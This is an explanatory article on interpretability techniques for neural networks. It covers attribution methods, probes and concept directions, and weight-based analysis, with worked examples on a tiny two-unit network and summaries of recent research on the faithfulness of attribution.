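# Attribution, latent manipulation and weight-based methods: three families of techniques for interpreting neural networks

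## Inputs, activations and weights: what an interpretation method can work on

Attribution, latent manipulation and weight-based methods are three families of techniques for interpreting neural networks, the mathematical models behind today's chatbots, image classifiers and chess programs. Interpreting a network means working out how it gets from an input to an output. This takes research because nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Developers choose a layout and a training procedure, and training then sets the numbers inside the network. A large model has billions of these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

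An interpretation method can work on a trained network's inputs, its activations (the intermediate values it computes from an input) or its weights (the stored numbers it uses in the computation). Attribution methods score parts of the input, or parts of the network, by how much they contributed to an output. Latent methods read or change the activations, and weight-based methods do the same with the weights.

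### A network with two hidden units

A neural network is a function built in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit, or neuron, in the first layer multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and usually adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on up to the output. Without the nonlinear step, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

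A very small example has two inputs, x1 and x2, two units in the middle (hidden units, because they are neither input nor output) and one output, f:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = h1 + 2·h2

This two-unit network has six weights: 1 and 1 for h1, 1 and −1 for h2, and 1 and 2 in the output layer. All the biases are zero. A forward pass is one trip through the layers from input to output. The forward passes for two inputs, A and B, go as follows.

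| Input | x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The values of h1 and h2 are activations, numbers that the network computes internally while processing one input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representations" and "activations" interchangeably, and the "latent" in latent manipulation refers to the same thing. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same for every input. For example, h2 is 2 on input A and 0 on input B, but the weights that produce it are 1 and −1 for both.

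The gradient measures how fast an output changes when some other quantity changes slightly. On input A, raising x1 from 3 to 3.1 raises f from 8 to 8.3, so the gradient of f with respect to x1 is 3. On input B, the same step raises f by 0.1, so the gradient is 1. The quantity that changes can also be an activation or a weight. The gradient of f with respect to the activation h2 is 2. The gradient with respect to the output weight on h2 equals h2, which is 2 on input A and 0 on input B.

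Finding the gradient for every weight by slightly changing one weight at a time would take roughly as many forward passes as there are weights. Backpropagation avoids this by following the forward pass with a backward pass, which starts at the output and uses the chain rule to compute each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the procedure in these two phases. With backpropagation, the computation needed for one training step is proportional to that needed for the prediction alone. According to *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), computing gradients was a bottleneck for the whole field until this was possible.

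Training uses gradients, computed in a backward pass, to adjust the weights so that an error measure falls. A researcher interpreting a trained network can run a backward pass from a chosen output, without changing the weights, to measure how sensitive that output is to each input or activation.

### Attention layers, MLP layers and the residual stream

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on the transformer, a larger network built from the same components. The transformer is also the main object of study in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field concerned with internal computation.

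A transformer language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector, the embedding, is the starting value of the token's residual stream: a running sum to which each later layer adds its output. A transformer layer makes two such additions, one from an attention layer and one from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Writing r for the residual stream at all positions in the text:

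r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

The attention layer moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares the vector there with itself and with the vectors at all earlier positions, and turns the comparisons into fractions that sum to one. It then mixes the vectors in those proportions, transforms the mixture and adds the result to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head's work separates into two parts, with one pair of matrices determining which tokens the head takes information from and another determining what information it takes and in what form it arrives.

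The fractions are called "attention weights", but they are activations, because the model computes them afresh for every text. The weights of an attention layer are its matrices.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix, applies ReLU or a similar function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The two-unit network is an MLP of this form, whose first matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and whose second is the single row (1, 2). A real MLP layer is much wider, typically with four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions. Large models stack many such layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96.

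After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Transformers also rescale the vectors before each attention and MLP layer, a step called layer normalisation. Analysts commonly fold most of this step into the neighbouring matrices and treat the remaining scale factor as a constant, which simplifies the algebra but makes the analysis somewhat less exact.

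### The three families, and where the division comes from

*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presented an open-source library for running interpretation methods on PyTorch models. To keep the code modular, Poupart grouped the methods by their "data stream and produced artifacts", meaning the data each method uses and the objects it produces. The three groups, attribution, latent manipulation and weights, each became a separate package in the library. The paper's summary of implemented methods lists 13 entries under attribution, eight under latent manipulation and six under weights.

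The division is an engineering choice. It groups methods that take in and return similar things and can share code, even if they rest on different ideas of what counts as explaining a network. Some methods fit awkwardly, and other surveys divide the field differently. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025), for instance, sorts methods by what they attribute an output to, with training data as a separate category. Still, a method's inputs and outputs are a sensible place to begin, since they determine what a researcher must have before using it.

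| Family | What goes in | What the method touches | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A model, an input and a chosen output, often with a baseline input for comparison | The dependence of that output on the input's features or on internal components | A score for each feature or component |
| Latent manipulation | A model and a set of inputs, often examples with and without some concept | Activations at one or more layers | A probe, a direction or a set of features; or a changed output |
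| Weight-based methods | A model's parameters, sometimes with data to guide or check the analysis | The parameters themselves | A description of structure in the weights; or an edited model |

The name "latent manipulation" is a little misleading, because many methods in that family read activations without changing them. A probe, for example, is a small separate model trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the network's activations.

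Each family also rests on an assumption about the model, and none of the three assumptions holds everywhere.

Attribution assumes that a contribution can be divided among parts. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the integrated gradients method, formalizes one version of this assumption as completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and for the baseline. In a transformer, some of the division takes little extra work. The final logits are a linear function of the residual stream, which is a sum, so an analyst can read off the direct contribution of each attention head and each MLP layer separately. Ferrando and colleagues write out the full sum.

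How to divide credit is less obvious when parts interact. In the two-unit network, lowering x2 from 3 to 1 raises h2 by 2 if x1 is 3 but leaves h2 unchanged if x1 is 1. The credit assigned to x2 therefore depends on the rule for splitting a joint effect, and we can't tell which rule is right just by checking that the credits add up to the correct total.

Latent methods are based on the assumption that concepts correspond to recoverable directions. A direction is a fixed combination of activations, such as two parts of one to one part of another, and the hope is that how much of this combination is present tracks the presence of a concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, which is a good reason to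 look for combinations instead of single activations. Hidden units in an MLP layer differ because the ReLU acts on each of them separately.

Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form covers all concepts, and the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form in the success of simple probes and in experiments where adding a single direction to the activations changes a model's behaviour as intended. They also list many counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

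Weight-based methods assume that structure in the parameters holds across inputs. They can find this structure without choosing inputs or running the model. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with methods that collect activations over a large dataset, whose conclusions inherit the dataset's biases. A transformer's residual stream makes the weight-based approach practical even for layers far apart. Multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe how much the later layer picks up of what the earlier one added to the stream.

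A connection in the weights may nonetheless have no effect on the output for a given input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the observation that networks do not seem to use all their parameters at once. One reason is that a ReLU unit at zero has no effect on anything after it. On input B, h2 is zero, so its output weight of 2 contributes nothing. Replacing that weight with 50 would leave f at 4 on input B but raise it from 8 to 104 on input A.

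Evidence from a language model is similarly mixed. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares connections computed from the weights with those active on one short prompt, "The team completed all". Two strong links between internal features appeared in both. But for one feature, the tokens with the strongest links in the weights, including "Penh" and "Gaulle", were essentially random and did not reflect what the feature does. Strong weights therefore suggest that a connection may matter, but it still needs to be tested on actual inputs.

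The two-unit network is simple enough to apply all three approaches to the same fact. Inputs A and B contain the same two numbers in opposite order, and the output is 8 for one and 4 for the other. A researcher using an attribution method would take B as the baseline and ask how much of the difference of 4 to assign to x1, which is 3 instead of 1, and how much to x2, which is 1 instead of 3. A researcher using a latent method would ask which activation, or combination of activations, distinguishes A from B, and what would happen to the output on B if it took the value it has on A. A researcher working on the weights would ask which of the six weights make the output depend on the order of the inputs, and how to change them so that order stops mattering for every input, not just these two.

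## Attribution to inputs: gradients, relevance propagation and removal

Input A of the two-unit network has x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, and the output is 8. Four common input attribution methods give x1 and x2 the scores (9, −1), (7, −1), (8, 0) and (4, 0). All four calculations are correct. The scores differ because the methods compare A with different things and use different rules to divide joint effects.

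### Gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient saliency uses the gradient itself as the score:

s_i = ∂f/∂x_i

A single backward pass gives the scores for all features. In image classification, f is usually the logit of one class, and plotting the scores as an image gives a saliency map. Near input A both hidden units are active, so f = (x1 + x2) + 2(x1 − x2) = 3·x1 − x2, and the scores are (3, −1). These scores are rates of change and do not divide the output of 8 between x1 and x2.

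Saliency maps of deep networks tend to look noisy, and some methods are designed to reduce the noise. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their saliency maps. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass.

Gradient times input converts the rates into contributions by multiplying each one by the feature's value:

s_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

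On A this gives 3 × 3 = 9 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which add up to 8. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores always add up to the output, because doubling the input doubles the output. The scores generally don't add up to the output if the network has biases.

Both methods can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. The function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero too, although the output would be lower by 1 if x were 0. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

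IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The baseline "represents the absence of a feature" (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*). In the flat example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

For input A with B as the baseline, the line runs from (1, 3) to (3, 1). On the first half, x2 is larger than x1, so h2 is zero and the gradient is (1, 1). On the second half, h2 is active and the gradient is (3, −1). The average gradient is (2, 0), and multiplying it by the changes in the inputs, 2 and −2, gives scores of (4, 0). The score for x2 is zero because lowering x2 from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 1, and lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 1 back. With a baseline of (0, 0), h2 is active along the whole line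 and the scores are (9, −1), the same as for gradient times input.

Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at points along the line, so integrated gradients requires one backward pass per point.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output value as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, describe its ε rule, under which each unit shares out its relevance among the units below in proportion to their terms in its weighted sum:

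R_i = Σ_j [a_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε)] · R_j, where z_j = Σ_k a_k·w_kj

Here a_i is the value of lower unit i, w_ij is the weight from i to upper unit j, and ε is a small number with the same sign as z_j that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, the calculation for input A is as follows.

1. The output has relevance 8. Its two terms are h1 = 4 and 2·h2 = 4, so each hidden unit receives 4.
2. The terms in h1 are x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, which total 4. Of the relevance of h1, x1 receives 3 and x2 receives 1.
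3. The terms in h2 are x1 = 3 and −x2 = −1, which total 2. Of the relevance of h2, x1 receives (3/2) × 4 = 6 and x2 receives (−1/2) × 4 = −2.
4. Adding up, x1 has 9 and x2 has −1.

This matches gradient times input, as it does for any ReLU network without biases. Other LRP rules give different results. The αβ rule handles positive and negative terms separately, with α − β = 1 to keep the total relevance constant. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive terms receive relevance. All the relevance of h2 then goes to x1, and the scores become (7, 1). They still add up to 8, but x2 has a positive score even though setting it to zero would raise the output to 9.

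Grad-CAM is a coarser method for convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position. The last convolutional layer produces one grid of activations per filter. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by the average gradient over that grid and adds up the results. The sum is a low-resolution heatmap, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Grad-CAM scores positions in a late layer, but researchers read each score as applying to the corresponding part of the image.

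### Occlusion and Shapley values

Removal methods need no gradients. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a reference value and records how far the output falls. Setting x1 to 0 while x2 stays at 1 lowers the output from 8 to 1, so x1 scores 7. Setting x2 to 0 while x1 stays at 3 raises the output from 8 to 9, so x2 scores −1. These scores add up to 6, but setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output by 8. The totals differ by 2 because the inputs interact. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 7 when x2 is 1, but by 9 when x2 is already 0.

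Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with interactions by averaging over all the orders in which features could arrive. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features in all, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. With zero standing for absence, the four values on A are v(∅) = 0, v({x1}) = 9, v({x2}) = 1 and v({x1, x2}) = 8. If x1 arrives first it adds 9, and if it arrives second it adds 7, so its score is 8. If x2 arrives first it adds 1, and if it arrives second it takes 1 away, so its score is 0. Exact computation requires the output for every subset. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical tools such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample.

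| Method | Reference for A | Scores (x1, x2) | Sum | Output difference | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (9, −1) | 8 | 8 | The local slope, extended back to zero |
| LRP, ε rule | None chosen | (9, −1) | 8 | 8 | Shares of each weighted sum |
| Occlusion | Zero, one feature at a time | (7, −1) | 6 | 8 | The effect of removing one feature and keeping the other |
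| Shapley values | (0, 0) | (8, 0) | 8 | 8 | The average effect of adding a feature, over all orders |
| Integrated gradients | B = (1, 3) | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | The effect accumulated on the straight line from B to A |

The two figures suit different purposes. A researcher who wants to know what would happen if x2 alone were missing should use the −1 from occlusion, while someone dividing the whole output between the two inputs might prefer the Shapley value of 0.

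### What the scores assume

All of these methods assume that the features are meaningful units. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that a person can learn almost nothing from a single pixel about why a classifier made its decision. Tokens are better, but a word like "positive" can play opposite roles depending on the words before it. Grouping pixels into regions or tokens into phrases helps, but the choice of grouping also affects the scores.

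These methods also need a value to represent a feature's absence, and zero is not always suitable. In a photograph, zero is black, and black may be what identifies the object. Yet gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero, and integrated gradients does the same for any feature that equals its baseline.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish three common meanings of "absent" in Shapley methods. An absent feature can take a fixed reference value, as in the calculation above. It can also take values drawn from the data, either regardless of the present features' values (interventional) or only if they fit with those values (conditional). The interventional and conditional meanings agree in general only when the features are independent.

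Suppose the dataset for the two-unit network contains only A and B, equally often, so the average output is 6. Under the interventional meaning, the Shapley values for A are (2, 0). Under the conditional meaning, they are (1, 1), because knowing either that x1 is 3 or that x2 is 1 is enough to identify the input as A, so the two features split the difference of 2 equally. The interventional scores describe how the network responds to its inputs, while the conditional scores also reflect statistical dependence between the inputs in the data.

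A further assumption is that effects can be divided additively among the features, with one number for each. Deng and colleagues show the difficulty by writing the network's output as a Taylor expansion, a sum of terms in the changes to the inputs. A term that involves one feature clearly belongs to that feature. They require the credit for a term that involves two features to go only to those two, but this doesn't determine how to split it between them.

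Finally, removal methods rely on the network behaving sensibly on altered inputs. In the two-unit network, occlusion used the altered inputs (0, 1) and (3, 0). In a real model, an altered input might be a photograph with a grey square in it or a sentence with a gap. If the training data contained nothing similar, the output may change because the input is strange, regardless of what the removed part contributed.

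### Axioms, and what they leave open

One way to choose among methods is to list the properties that any acceptable method should have. Completeness, the adding-up requirement, can be written as:

Σ_i φ_i = f(x) − f(x′)

Under the integrated gradients paper's definition of sensitivity, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate this on the flat function above. A companion requirement is that any feature that never affects the output must get a score of zero. Names vary between papers, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses "sensitive" for this second requirement. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two models to equal the sum of the two models' scores. Implementation invariance requires any two networks that compute the same function to get equal scores.

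These axioms rule out some methods, but more than one method satisfies them all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both do, yet with (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives A the scores (9, −1) and Shapley values give it (8, 0). They differ because Shapley values use the output at (0, 1), where h2 is zero, and the straight line used by integrated gradients does not pass near that point. The axioms also do not determine the baseline, and changing it from (0, 0) to B lowered the integrated-gradients score of x1 from 9 to 4.

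The disagreement is large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means identical orderings, and 0 means unrelated ones. Some commonly used methods agree closely, but this isn't strong evidence that their scores are correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that the standard axioms tend to make methods produce similar scores.

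### Sanity checks and the replies to them

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to test attribution methods without knowing the correct scores. They reasoned that an attribution map explaining a trained network should change when the network changes.

They ran two tests. In the parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the data test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them with more than 95% accuracy, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The networks included Inception v3 (a large image classifier) and smaller models trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

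Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation barely changed in the parameter test, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using any network. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their maps still looked like the original picture after randomisation, because both methods multiply by the input, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the signed maps before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

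Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had influenced these failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so trained and random networks may both respond to it, and it could then be correct for their maps to look similar. They built tasks in which the relevant part of the image was known and a random network would not be expected to favour it. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained separate networks to identify the digit or the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in each case, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. On these tasks it passed the sanity check as convincingly as plain gradients did.

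In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised these randomisation tests. Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, which had scored poorly on such tests. They proved that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score on the similarity measure, because unrelated noise maps don't resemble each other, so the test favours noisy methods. They also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should still leave the grass out after the top layers are randomised. When they measured instead how well the attribution scores predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than plain gradients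 and integrated gradients.

Part of the original finding still holds. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input under certain conditions, including random weights. The two replies undermine the use of the test to rank methods, or to discard one after a failure on a single task, but neither defends using a map that ignores the model.

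### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that any complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how a model behaves. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, are both complete and linear. The result holds for any reasonably rich class of models, including neural networks.

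Two models with a single input x are enough to show the core of the problem:

P(x) = 2·ReLU(x)

Q(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 2)

Both models give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 6 at x = 3, so any method that satisfies completeness must give x a score of 6 in both cases. But a small increase in x raises the output of P at a rate of 2 and lowers the output of Q at the same rate. No rule for interpreting the score can therefore determine whether the output will rise or fall. The argument extends by linearity to models with many features, since the same bend can be added to one feature's part of the model at a time.

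This worst-case result shows that a complete and linear method guarantees nothing about local behaviour, but it does not establish how often the scores mislead on networks that people actually train. The plain gradient is not complete, but it answers this particular question correctly, giving 2 for P and −2 for Q. The result matters most for tasks such as recourse, where a rejected loan applicant wants to know which change would reverse the decision, and finding spurious features, which a model relies on although they are irrelevant to the task. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For Q, evaluating the model at 3.1 gives 5.8, which shows the direction of the effect without any attribution method.

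*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can differ in which one they rely on. A faithful ranking then has to reverse from one model to another, which makes it unstable. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the scores of two features with correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.9, one of two nearly interchangeable features therefore scores about five times as high as the other. A ranking can avoid the contradiction by declaring such features tied. Instability across retrained models may not matter for explaining one particular model, but it does matter for learning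 which features are important in the world.

### Choosing a target in generated text

A language model produces its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, whereas an image classifier has one output to explain. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score for generated text has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the quantity being explained, what is held fixed, the target output, the generation process and the features that may receive credit.

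Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", since those words make a French adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit instead, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but it would be a mistake to take the first as evidence that the prompt hardly mattered, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Someone investigating an invented fact in a summary could make the same mistake and conclude that the source document had no effect on it.

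Nguyen ran integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, as it answered 120 factual questions. The model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution (ignoring signs), the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the formatting tokens of the chat template the remaining 36%. When Nguyen allowed only prompt tokens to receive credit, the ranking of those tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with their earlier ranking, and about half of the top five changed. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its logit also changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two.

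The completeness guarantee also does not fully hold for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The router can switch experts as integrated gradients moves along its line, which makes the output jump. Gradients measure only smooth change, so the integral leaves out the jump. The unexplained part was 56% of the output difference at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. Holding the choice of experts fixed cut it to 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200.

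Nguyen correctly notes that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to a method that isn't complete. That removes a proof that the method can fail, but it isn't evidence that the method works. Removal tests provide better evidence. The rankings beat random orderings on 91% of targets when the highest-scoring tokens were deleted first and on 78% when they were restored first. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22), so on this model, checking whether the scores add up is a poor way to tell whether the ranking is useful.

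### Controlling how much information a test retains

Removal tests can be biased too. A test from 2024 uses each token's score as the probability of keeping that token and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. It has a sufficiency version, which keeps high-scoring tokens, and a comprehensiveness version, which removes them. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can do well by giving high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while integrated gradients kept 18, and the random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089).

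Their correction raises every score to a power, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected fraction of tokens, π. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the area under the curve as each method's final score. They compared nine sets of scores, one of them random, on five datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

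On sufficiency, every method now beat random scores on average. Random scores averaged 0.427 on one model and 0.365 on the other, while the best methods reached 0.505 and 0.467. On comprehensiveness, some methods did no better than random scores. On one model, raw attention weights averaged 0.768, below the random average of 0.779. On the other, gradient times input averaged 0.493, below the random average of 0.499, and integrated gradients only matched it. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in the same paper, had the highest comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520.

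The methods' advantage over random scores also appeared mainly when the test kept more than half of the tokens. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top tokens in the wrong order. The figures are provisional because Huang and Chan approximated integrated gradients with only 16 steps, which may have put it at a disadvantage, and because the test still deletes a token by setting its embedding to zero, which does not occur in ordinary text.

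### Faithfulness as agreement and validity

That last problem is central to the definition of faithfulness that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which builds language models designed to be interpretable, and the group includes Adebayo and Nguyen. They define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, such as removing single tokens, with two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the measured effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance. Validity requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs.

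The two-unit network shows why the definition has to include the set of interventions. Removing x1 from A lowers the output by 7, removing x2 raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 8.

| Scores for A | Error for removing x1 | Error for removing x2 | Error for removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (7, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input (9, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values (8, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

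Occlusion agrees perfectly for single removals but is the worst of the three for removing both inputs. No pair of scores can predict all three effects exactly, because the effects of the single removals, 7 and −1, do not add up to 8, the effect of removing both. Shapley values have the smallest maximum error in the table, and with a tolerance of 1 they are the only scores there that meet the agreement condition for all three removals.

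Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to criticise most existing methods. Gradients measure tiny changes, while people usually want to know the effect of removing something, and the two agree only if the model is close to linear over that distance. Occlusion and SHAP measure larger changes but typically put zeros or random tokens in the gap, which violates validity. The solution in their own model, Steerling-8B, is to build absence into training. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so the mask is a familiar sign that a token is missing. The score of token i is then

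α_i = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x with token i masked)

where ℓ_y is the logit of output token y. This is occlusion with a reference value that the model knows how to handle.

Most chatbots are trained to predict the next token, without masked inputs. Removal scores for them therefore fail the validity condition unless the models get further training on inputs with missing tokens. Madsen and colleagues accept that ordinary methods may still give accurate scores on such models, but argue that nothing guarantees it. Nguyen's removal tests on OLMoE suggest that the scores are often good enough anyway. But those tests also altered inputs in ways OLMoE had not been trained on, so anyone who insists on validity has reason to doubt both the tests and the scores.

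## Finding concepts in activations: probes, concept directions and sparse features

Attribution methods score parts of the input, such as pixels or words. To find out whether a chatbot represents a request as dangerous, researchers have to look at its activations, the values it computes from those words. They can choose a concept in advance and train a probe to detect it, or use an algorithm to find candidate concepts.

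### Recording activations and training a probe

Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect inputs with and without the concept, such as sentences in the past tense and sentences in other tenses.
2. Run each input through the model and save the activation vector h from one chosen place, such as the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from h, leaving the model's own weights alone.
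4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on inputs it has not seen.

It matters where activations are read, since a concept may be easy to read in one layer and absent in another. In *INTERPRETO*, a software library for explaining language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) recommend using a single summary token for text classifiers and every token for models that generate text.

The usual classifier is a linear probe trained by logistic regression. It turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

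p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability the probe gives to the correct labels. The vector w is a concept direction because moving h along w raises the probe's estimated probability that the concept is present.

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

The two methods can disagree even on very simple data. Take four inputs to the two-unit network, with "x2 is 1" as the concept.

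| x1 | x2 | Concept present | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | No | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The average activations are (4, 2) with the concept and (2, 2) without it, so the difference of means is (2, 0). This direction uses only h1, which can't completely separate the groups because one example in each has h1 = 3. Logistic regression approaches the direction (1, −1), which separates them perfectly.

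The difference of means, v, ignores how the activations vary within each group, while logistic regression accounts for this variation. If both groups have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier uses the direction Σ⁻¹v. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within each group. The two methods give the same direction when this variation is equal in every direction.

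In this network the probe's direction is correct, because raising x2 by 1 adds 1 to h1 and subtracts 1 from h2. The difference of means is off because x1 also happens to be larger, on average, in the examples with the concept. But a different network could produce the same four pairs of activations. Its concept might add 2 to h1 and leave h2 alone, while something unrelated raised both units together. The difference of means would then be the concept's true effect, and the probe would subtract h2 only to cancel noise. We therefore can't tell from the activations alone which direction is correct. Balancing the examples would fix the difference of means in the first network. If x1 took the values 2 and 4 in both groups, the difference of means would also be (1, −1).

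### Testing with concept activation vectors

A direction that separates the examples may not affect the model's output. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to check whether it does. For example, TCAV can test whether an image classifier's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

The researcher first trains a linear probe to separate activations for striped images from activations for random ones. The concept activation vector v is the probe's direction, pointing towards the striped side. The next step is to compute, for every zebra image x, how fast the zebra logit f changes as the activations move along v:

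S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v

The gradient here is with respect to the activations h, not the pixels. The TCAV score is the fraction of the zebra images for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

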